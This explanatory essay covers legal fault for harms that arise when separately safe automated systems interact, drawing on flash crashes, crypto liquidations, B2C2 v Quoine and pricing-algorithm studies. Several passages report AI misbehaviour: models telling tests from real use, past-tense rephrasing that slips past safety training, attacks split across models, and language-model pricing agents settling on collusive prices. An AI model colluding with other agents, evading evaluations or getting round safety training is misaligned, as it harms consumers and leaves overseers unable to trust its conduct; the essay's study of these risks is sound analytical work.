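# Assigning fault for harms that arise only when separately safe AI systems interact

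## What an interaction harm is, and what the law means by fault

A hospital's ordering program adds to its next order whenever a delivery falls short. The hospital's supplier runs a program that sends less to any customer whose orders suddenly jump, because a jump often means hoarding. One late truck leaves the hospital ten boxes of a drug short, so the first program orders more, the second sends less, and the shortfall grows with each delivery. Eventually a patient goes without treatment while the supplier's shelves are full, even though both programs have done what their makers designed them to do.

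The patient has suffered an *interaction harm*, a harm that automated systems cause when they operate together but that none of them would cause alone. Stock-trading programs, pricing algorithms, online services and AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks for someone) can all produce one. Engineers may miss such harms if they only test each system by itself. The harms are also a problem for courts, because a person who seeks compensation usually has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was faulty.

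### Components, loops and cascades

A *component* is one AI system or automated program that one party builds or runs and tests on its own. It is *separately safe* if it meets a stated safety standard in those tests, under stated assumptions about its surroundings. Suppose the hospital's program passed its tests against a simulated supplier that always shipped the full order, and the supplier's program passed against simulated customers whose orders did not depend on earlier deliveries. Both assumptions were reasonable, but both became false once the two programs interacted.

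Calling an AI system "safe" therefore means little without saying by what standard and in what surroundings. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ranked twelve models on four safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and found little agreement between the rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none, was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural, since one benchmark measured compliance with harmful requests, two measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's working material, and the fourth measured rule-breaking under pressure to hit a target. But a company that calls its agent safe based on one of these benchmarks has shown little about what the others measure. The surroundings matter too, because a model that is safe while it can only write text may become unsafe once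 it has tools, as Li and colleagues point out.

The two programs in the example form a *feedback loop*, in which each component's output becomes, directly or through others, its own later input. A loop can amplify a disturbance or dampen it, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The outcome depends on the *loop gain*, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied on each trip round the loop. Say the hospital's program orders 1.5 extra boxes for every box missing, and the supplier's program holds back 0.8 of a box for every extra box in an order. A shortfall of 10 boxes then leads to 15 extra boxes in the next order, which leads to a shortfall of 12. The loop gain is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and after ten rounds the hospital is about 62 boxes short. If the supplier's figure were 0.6, the gain would be 0.9, and after ten rounds the shortfall would be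 between three and four boxes. Real loops have delays and limits that a single number leaves out, but even in this simple case, a tester who knows only one of the two figures cannot tell whether the pair is safe.

A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from component to component along their connections. It does not need a loop. If the hospital's program gave up on the first supplier and bought all of a second supplier's stock, and the second supplier's other customers then bought all of a third's, the shortage would spread without returning to where it began.

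Some interaction harms are predictable. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define *emergent behaviour* as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from its individual components. They add that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, which has been proven for some formal definitions of safety. The drug shortage would not count under their definition of emergent behaviour, because anyone who knew both rules could have predicted it by multiplying 1.5 by 0.8. Nobody did, because different companies held the two figures. It is much easier to find someone at fault for missing a harm that a short calculation would have revealed than for missing one that nobody could have predicted.

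### What an interaction harm is not

Suppose instead that the supplier's program had misread orders in dozens as orders in single boxes. The hospital would have run short whatever program it used. The supplier's program would have had a hidden defect, because it fell below its own standard and the tests missed it. One way to tell whether a component has a hidden defect or the harm came from an interaction is to replace the neighbouring component with one that behaves as the testers assumed. If the harm still occurs, the component being tested was already defective.

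The answer is often less clear with AI agents, because passing a test is weak evidence that an agent has no defect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, reports that models now commonly distinguish test settings from real use. It also cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got it past safety training. Some apparent interaction harms among agents will probably turn out to be ordinary defects that the other agents merely exposed.

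Deliberate misuse can also involve several components that each look safe. Hammond and colleagues describe how an attacker can split a cyberattack into innocuous steps and give each step to a different model. The damage depends on the combination, but a culprit intended it. If the same steps combine inadvertently, with every operator acting in good faith, the resulting damage is an interaction harm. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) draws a similar distinction between AI as a tool for committing crime and unlawful outcomes that arise among the machines themselves.

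Independent errors can also add up to a failure without any interaction. If a job has twenty steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This rate can be predicted exactly by testing each step separately, and raising each step's reliability to about 99.7% would bring the whole job up to 95%. The calculation no longer holds when a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next more likely, which is how a cascade begins, or when components share a weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, which could happen even if the agents never exchanged a message.

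### What a claimant has to prove

Causing harm is different from being at fault. If a child runs into the road and a careful driver hits them, the driver has caused an injury without being at fault. Negligence is the usual fault-based claim between people who have no contract with each other. In English law, as in most common-law countries, it has roughly the following elements.

| Element | What the claimant must show | In the drug shortage |
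|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care | Did the supplier owe care to the hospital's patients? |
| Breach | The defendant's conduct fell below the care the law requires | Should either firm have asked how the other's program would react? |
| Factual causation | That conduct in fact contributed to the harm | Would the patient have had the drug under a different rule? |
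| Scope of liability | The harm is among the risks the duty covers and is not too remote | Is a runaway shortage the kind of risk the supplier had to guard against? |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss that courts compensate | The patient's injury |

Courts sometimes divide the list more finely. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the UK Supreme Court set out six questions, including which risks a duty covers and whether the particular loss is linked to those risks. Mondaq's *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional negligence* explains that the six questions do not replace the traditional formula of duty, breach, causation and damage.

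The fullest recent account of how these rules apply to AI is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law, published it in July 2026. The statement covers only unintended harms and does not bind any court, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. Whittaker was one of the experts the drafters consulted. The statement's central conclusion, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that English law can generally deal with unintended AI harms without a new regime for AI.

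That confidence is easiest to share where one system injures one person. Interaction harms make nearly every element harder to establish, though not equally. Damage is simple to show when someone is hurt, but harder when the loss is purely financial, as it mostly is with trading and pricing programs, because English courts allow negligence claims for such loss only in limited circumstances. Whether strangers owe each other a duty is uncertain. The drafters expect contracts to allocate most liability within an AI supply chain, but the owners of components that meet on an open network may have no contract. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for deploying agents across organisational boundaries, describes a trend towards such dealings. One possible basis for a duty is the creation of a "source of danger". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists the possibility that developers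 could be liable on this basis among the statement's more surprising findings.

Breach is the most serious obstacle. If every firm met its safety standard, the claimant has to argue that the standard was not enough and that a careful firm would have considered how its program would behave alongside other firms' programs. Hammond and colleagues observe that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should reasonably have expected it, neither might be liable. By contrast, Freshfields quotes the UK drafters' view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That exception matters greatly for interaction harms, because each act may be foreseeable even if their combination is not.

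English courts normally decide factual causation with the *but-for test*, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. When several systems contribute to a harm, the test can count all of them as causes or none. In the drug shortage, both rules count as causes because a sufficient change to either would have stopped the shortage from growing, and the test cannot rank them. If fifty hospitals used the same ordering program, removing any one might leave the shortage just as bad, so no single hospital would count as a cause even though together they drained the supply. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes a doctrine for this situation, *material contribution to damage*, and reports that the drafters see no reason why it could not apply to AI. But the doctrine concerns several *wrongdoers*, so it helps only a claimant who has already proved breach.

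Scope of liability depends partly on whether another component's reaction is part of the risk or a separate event that breaks the chain of causation. The drafters compare misuse of AI to a stabbing, for which a knife manufacturer is generally not liable because the criminal's independent decision intervenes. An automatic reply to an order is hardly such a decision. The drafters treat autonomous acts of AI differently from misuse, but they leave the outcome to the facts of each case. A claimant who succeeds on every element may still face several defendants who dispute their shares. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability, which lets the claimant recover the whole loss from any one responsible party, could help.

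*Strict liability* removes the need to prove breach. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a claimant must show that a product had a *defect*, meaning it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused damage. The care its maker took is irrelevant. But the drafters think the Act will apply to AI only in fairly narrow circumstances, mainly where the AI is part of a physical product. Elsewhere, if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which in practice means on the victim. The Law Commission, which reviews English law and recommends reforms, is examining how product liability should apply to software. Even under a broader Act, the patient would still have to identify a defective product, and so argue about whether people may expect an ordering program to be safe with the supplier its maker imagined or with the suppliers it will actually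 deal with.

### How researchers see the problem

The most widely used map of the subject is the taxonomy in Hammond and colleagues. They distinguish three failure modes by what the agents are trying to do. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate; in *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

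- information asymmetries, where agents hold private information;
- network effects, where small changes in agents or their connections transform the behaviour of the group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, which include feedback loops;
- difficulties of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or capabilities that its members lack;
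- multi-agent security, which covers new kinds of attack.

The drug shortage would count as miscoordination if both firms wanted the patient to have the drug, and the risk factors would be private information and a feedback loop. The taxonomy is broader than interaction harm because it includes deliberate attacks. It also classifies failures by the agents' goals, whereas a court looks at the conduct of the people and companies behind them, so classifying a failure as miscoordination does not determine who is liable.

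*Agentic Microphysics*, a 2026 manifesto, argues that harmful group behaviour arises from local rules of interaction, and that those rules are design choices. If so, someone made those choices, often the *platform operator*, the party that runs the exchange, marketplace or network where components interact.

The problem gets more attention in some parts of the literature than in others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found 163 that engaged substantially with the other field or its concerns. Six of the 163 discussed the idea that individual safety does not establish collective safety, which made it the rarest of fifteen themes. The count does not cover the remaining papers, and safety researchers do study collusion among agents. In Li and colleagues' survey, 9 of 40 benchmarks tested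 for unsafe behaviour that emerges from interactions between agents. That is a respectable share, but only one benchmark in the set used live systems.

Evidence from actual use is scarcer. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that empirical evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems "remains limited", and that the risks may grow as such systems become more common. *Aligning AI Teams*, a November 2026 experimental study of Anthropic's Claude models, found that safety properties trained into a single model do not automatically carry over to a team of the same models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers do not currently train language-model agents to handle strategic dealings with competing or hostile agents, though people increasingly use them for such dealings. Evidence from deployment may be limited because interaction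 harms among AI agents are still rare, or because few operators keep the logs that would reveal them.

Simpler automated systems have interacted in the real world for much longer, and they provide the best-documented cases, including the 2010 flash crash on the US stock market. Bengio and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far research on older systems applies to agents that run on language models. But fault is much easier to study in the older cases, because investigators could often read the rules each program followed.

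## Flash crashes among trading programs that worked as designed

On 6 May 2010 US share prices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent nearly five months reconstructing this *flash crash*. They published their findings on 30 September 2010 in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

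### The crash step by step

The crash began in the market for E-Mini futures, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the staff report.

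A rule like this uses trading volume as a sign of how much the market can absorb. On the three previous days, about 5,900 contracts changed hands each minute, according to data in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in about two hours and twenty minutes. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first thirteen minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

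Much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They bought from the fund at first, but soon reached the most they were willing to hold and began to sell, often to each other. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, calls this the "hot potato" effect. Contracts changed hands repeatedly without reaching anyone who wanted to keep them, but each trade counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reported this link between volume and selling the day after the findings came out, and *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the same day, identified it as a feedback loop.

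Since the program sold 9% of recent volume, each contract it sold had to generate about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute for the loop gain to reach 1. The fourteen-second burst shows how fast contracts could circulate, but it does not measure the gain, because other people were selling too.

The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares or index funds. Many share-trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour, some as low as one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60%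 away from those securities' 2:40 prices.

By then the futures price had already started to recover. At 2:45:28 buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-Mini market, had a safeguard that stopped trading if a chain of automatic sell orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. The safeguard halted trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no order could execute. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

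Nobody repaired anything during the five-second halt, and the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, by which time the price was climbing. One would expect this recovery if the harm came from the feedback loop between the programs rather than from any one program, although bargain hunters might have ended the fall without a halt.

### What the trading records support

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the high-frequency traders had behaved abnormally. They used audit-trail data that recorded the buyer's and seller's accounts for every trade over four days, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed sixteen very active accounts as high-frequency traders using only the three days before the crash, so that the crash could not affect who was in the group. They then measured, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with prices.

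Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant overall change in that relationship while prices fell. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the halt, it sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as prices dropped further. Kyle concludes that these traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash, though their selling made the later part of the fall worse.

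The flash crash is a strong example of an interaction harm. The most active programs seem to have traded on 6 May as they had on 3, 4 and 5 May, when no crash followed. The fund's program also followed its instructions. Its rule was based on the assumption that more volume means more willing buyers, which failed because of how the other programs traded.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied completed trades and could not see cancelled orders. A statistical test that finds no change in a group can also miss a change in one member. Slower intermediaries, whom the study calls market makers, did change their trading pattern, so the claim that the programs "worked as designed" is better supported for the fastest traders than for everyone. The study also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators' staff based part of that account on an early version of the study.

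Others dispute how much the fund contributed to the crash. The CME defended its orders as legitimate hedging and noted that they made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while they were executing. But the program was built to stay near 9% however fast it sold, so the second figure does little to show that its selling was harmless. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would execute at once against waiting bids, which would mean it waited for buyers to accept its prices. But Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half its sell orders were market orders, which execute at the best price available. They also argue that the usual arbitrage link between E-Minis and the matching index fund may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that trading had become dangerously one-sided hours before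 the crash. The size of each contribution is still open to argument, but none of these studies shows that the fund's program malfunctioned.

A program can work as designed and still be carelessly designed. Within the previous twelve months, the same fund company had made a sale at least as large using methods that took account of price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. A claimant would say that the company knew a safer method, but regulators brought no case against it.

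### A manipulator and a faulty installation

Prosecutors did pursue one person, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London. US authorities had him arrested in 2015, nearly five years after the crash. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On 6 May his program had kept large sell orders in the market and changed them thousands of times to stop them from executing. Prosecutors alleged that this added to the imbalance behind the crash.

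Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention. The plea established that he had deceived other traders over several years, but not that he caused the flash crash, and prosecutors never had to prove the manipulation charges at trial. The spoofing count could not have covered his trading on 6 May, because Congress created that offence in the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010.

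The causal claim has serious problems. Sarao switched off his program about five minutes before the futures price reached its low, he used similar tactics on many days without a crash, and the regulators' 104-page report does not mention him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied exchange data for *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) and thought it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash or that he could have foreseen it. He may have made a fragile market slightly more fragile. The case shows that punishing someone for dishonesty is much easier than establishing that their conduct produced a collective failure.

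Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 look like a flash crash from outside, but they came from a faulty software installation. A technician at the US trading firm installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, activated old code the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

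The eighth server would have sent those orders whichever firms were on the other side, so a test of Knight's system alone could have exposed the fault. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for lacking adequate controls. It only had to compare what Knight did with what a market access rule required, and did not need a theory of how markets behave as a whole.

### What the programmer knew: B2C2 v Quoine

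After the flash crash, US exchanges used their existing rules on clearly erroneous trades to cancel those at least 60% away from the earlier price. Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, tried to cancel trades in 2017 without such a rule. The dispute led to *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision and the leading judgment on contracts made between trading programs.

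On 13 April 2017, Quoine's staff changed some passwords but by mistake did not update the program that placed the company's own buy and sell orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade two cryptocurrencies, ether and bitcoin, for each other. Quoine did about 98% of the *market-making* on its exchange, which means continuously offering prices at which others can trade, so the supply of orders slowly ran down.

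Six days later the shortage set off other programs. Quoine's system valued customers' positions by calculating what it would cost to close them using the orders then available. With few orders left, it calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. B2C2, another market-maker, ran a program that based its prices on other people's orders. When the program found too few orders, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoins per ether, although the going rate was about 0.04.

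The programs made thirteen trades at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's written terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had warned in a separate risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore relied mainly on the law of mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

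Neither side's staff knew about the trades until they were over, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted. The trial judge ruled in 2019 that the programmer's did, and a majority of the appeal court agreed in 2020. Both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority reasoned that the programmer's state of mind was the best guide to what B2C2 knew. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. It would also count anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

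The programmer had not learned of Quoine's problem by then. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, after first trying higher figures. The majority said that to foresee the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. The customers were wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, but the prices were what the programs had been written to produce. Quoine lost on breach of contract but defeated a separate claim that it held the bitcoins on trust.

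Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented on the issue of mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. B2C2's programmer had in fact emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them should not have to accept the result of an obvious breakdown.

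His test fits interaction harms better in one respect. The majority's test depends on whether someone foresaw the type of mistake, and these harms usually occur because nobody did. But the majority's approach gives traders more certainty, and an exchange can avoid the problem by writing a cancellation rule into its contracts. The outcome also put the cost of the breach on the company whose oversight had started the chain of events, though the court based that result on the contract, not on negligence. The court confined its reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

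### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Automatic sales to protect lenders caused trouble again, on a much larger scale, on 10 October 2025. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) recounts how a surprise announcement of US tariffs on Chinese goods sent cryptocurrency prices down sharply. Many traders had borrowed to make their bets, and exchanges *liquidated* more than $19 billion of these positions within 24 hours, closing them by force because the traders' collateral no longer covered the risk.

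Liquidation forms an obvious feedback loop, since a forced sale pushes down the price, and the lower price can trigger more forced sales. It is tempting to assume that the loop ran out of control. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, was able to check this on one exchange, Hyperliquid, which publishes every forced trade. The study estimates a *branching ratio*, the loop gain of a chain of liquidations:

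branching ratio = (proportional price fall per dollar of forced sales) × (dollars of new forced sales per unit of proportional price fall)

With a ratio above 1, each round of forced sales would be larger than the last. The ratio was highest in the first half-hour of the crash, at about 0.195, so each dollar of forced sales led to about 20 cents more in the next round. Over all rounds, this adds up to 1/(1 − 0.195), or about $1.24 for each initial dollar. A direct count gave a smaller increase of 14%, from $644 million in forced sales reaching the order book in that half-hour to $733 million over nearly sixteen hours.

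Part of the reason is that Hyperliquid had a backstop fund. After the crash began, the fund took over about 63% of the forced sales without passing them through the open market. The exchange also used *auto-deleveraging*, which closes other traders' positions, often profitable ones, when losses exceed what the usual safeguards can cover. This protected the exchange at the expense of traders who had done nothing wrong. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of these closures that day across 75 coins.

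The measurement weakens the case for calling the October 2025 crash a runaway interaction, at least on Hyperliquid. Most of the forced selling there came from the initial shock, and the loop added a modest amount. But prices on different exchanges move together, so a forced sale on one can trigger liquidations on another. Garcia Seuma did not measure this loop between exchanges and predicts higher ratios on exchanges without a similar backstop.

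The argument over fault has centred on Binance, the largest exchange, where some coins traded far below their prices elsewhere. According to the data company CoinGecko, Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, blamed a Binance promotion that encouraged customers to borrow repeatedly against a token called USDe. Binance denied this. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports Binance's position that the market crashed first and that USDe and two other tokens lost their normal value afterwards. If so, the tokens' loss of value could have worsened the crash but not started it.

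Binance nonetheless acknowledged "technical issues" that contributed to customers' losses. It paid about $283 million within two days and then promised another $300 million, as Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reported. In January 2026, its founder, Changpeng Zhao, still called claims that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). These positions are compatible, because a company can accept that faults on its own exchange hurt its customers while denying that it caused a worldwide fall. Customers who lost money because of the wider fall had no comparable company to ask for compensation.

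### Trading pauses and programs that learn

US regulators responded to the flash crash by extending to individual stocks the trading pause that had worked in the futures market. The SEC worked with exchanges on the first version, introduced in June 2010, which stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A later system added price bands, which prevent trades outside a set range around the recent price. Regulators have also introduced rules on testing trading algorithms before use, but pauses don't require anyone to know in advance which programs will interact badly.

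Pauses can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015 the new system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders who keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds could not do so reliably when the fund or some of those shares had stopped trading. Some funds fell much further than their holdings. A market-wide halt avoids this mismatch, but cryptocurrency exchanges have no common halt.

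Financial authorities now worry about trading programs that learn their strategies from data. The International Monetary Fund recommended in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that authorities and exchanges consider new circuit breakers for fast AI-driven trading. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms using similar models could all sell at once. It also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely, without its human managers intending or knowing about it. Such a model might even discover spoofing by itself, an offence that US law defines by the intent to cancel an order before it executes. Sarao's guilty plea settled the question of his intent, but if a program taught itself to spoof, prosecutors might find no person who had intended it.

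## Pricing algorithms that react to each other

Online sellers often let programs set their prices, and many of these programs use rivals' prices as an input. Two firms that have never had contact can therefore end up in a feedback loop. Sometimes prices climb until somebody notices they are absurd. More worryingly, prices can settle at a level that looks normal but is higher than competition would produce, and the sellers then have no reason to complain.

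### The $23.7 million book about flies

In spring 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

One seller, profnath, charged 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook, which charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Because this multiplier, the loop gain, was above 1, the prices kept rising. From an assumed starting price of $100, the price would reach about $1,080 after ten rounds and about $23.4 million after 52. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a publishing blog, reports that the actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

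Each rule is reasonable by itself. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival, and that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. A tester who ran each program against a rival price fixed at $100 would have seen prices of $99.83 and $127.06 and found nothing wrong. The prices spiraled only because the two rules interacted, but a price ceiling in either program would have stopped the spiral, so a claimant could have argued quite easily that the sellers were careless. There was no obvious claimant, though, because nobody seems to have paid the inflated prices. The spiral ended when profnath noticed and cut its price to about $106.

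### How programs learn to keep prices high

Prices that are too high but still plausible can do more damage. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), *algorithmic collusion* occurs when independent pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The paper traces the concept to around 2015. The term is slightly misleading because the algorithms don't have to exchange any messages.

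Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. Each shop's daily sales, in units, equal 120, minus twice its own price in dollars, plus its rival's price. If each shop chooses the most profitable price given what the other charges, both end up at $40 and earn $3,200 a day. If both charge $60, each earns $3,600, which is the most they can earn while charging the same price. But a shop that cuts its price from $60 to $45 earns $4,050 that day, while its rival earns $2,700.

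The first shop gains $450 from the cut. If the rival responds with a price war in which both charge $40 for two days, the first shop loses $800 compared with staying at $60. A shop that expects this response will keep its price at $60.

A program can learn this lesson by trial and error. In *Q-learning*, a common method, the program keeps a table of scores. Each score estimates the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation, such as "we both charged $60 yesterday". The program usually charges the price with the highest score but occasionally tries another at random. It then updates the score of the price it charged:

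new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts.

At first both programs charge almost random prices. Eventually one undercuts a high price and makes a large profit. The other program's table gradually comes to give a low price the highest score when its rival's price is low, which makes the next few rounds unprofitable for the program that cut first. Because the formula includes the value of the new situation, those poor rounds gradually lower the score for undercutting. Both programs also learn that raising prices again pays better than staying low. Economists call the response to a cut *punishment*, although nobody wrote a rule for retaliation and the program is only charging the price with the highest score.

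### The experiments

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello. They put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market with 15 possible prices. Each program's memory held only the previous round's prices. The programs usually captured between 70% and 90% of the gap between competitive profit and monopoly profit. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both returned to roughly their earlier prices within several rounds. High prices alone could have had many explanations, but the response to the forced cut showed that the programs punished price cuts.

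Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced the Q-learning programs with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a similar market. Each agent saw recent prices, sales and profits, and could write notes to use in later rounds. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level.

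Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. They were higher when the instructions warned against actions that would undermine profitability than when the instructions reminded the agent that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. In their notes, the agents also expressed concern about price wars. A firm could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law, so it would be hard to infer an intention to collude from the prompt.

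### Would this happen in a real market?

One objection is that learning takes too long. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, including about 850,000 in one typical setting. At one price change an hour, that is 97 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern learning method that can choose any price rather than one from a short list. Its programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That is still nearly six years at one change an hour, but only about five weeks at one a minute. Language models need far less practice because they start with general knowledge of business.

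Firms could also train their programs in a simulator before using them. But in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that cooperation broke down and prices fell back to the competitive level when programs were paired with rivals they had not trained with. The programs had learned to cooperate with a particular partner. Customers benefit from this, although programs that keep learning after deployment might adapt to each other again.

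The results also depend on how the programs learn and how many sellers compete. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets where different language models compete, cites earlier work in which prices depended on whether a program learned from *counterfactual payoffs*, meaning what it would have earned at prices it did not charge. Most of the research covers markets with only two sellers, and theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the share of the possible extra profit that the programs earned fell from about 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

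The most important objection for assigning fault is that prices may be high because the programs failed to learn, not because they learned to collude. If so, a firm with better software could undercut its rivals, and the problem might disappear as the technology improves. Frick's results partly support this view, since the learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. But in the other high-price cases, the best available cut typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent, so a rival with better software would have had little reason to undercut.

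Modelling errors can also raise profits. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines programs that repeatedly fit a wrong model of demand and then choose the best price under that model. In the two-shop example, suppose both programs leave the rival's price out of their models and happen to raise and lower their prices together. When both prices rise by $1, each shop loses two sales because of its own increase and gains one because of its rival's. Each program records a net loss of one sale and estimates that customers are half as sensitive to price as they really are. The best price under that estimate is $60, the same price a cartel would choose. Neither program has threatened or punished the other, and each shop's programmer could truthfully call the cause a modelling error.

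### Petrol stations, Amazon and flats

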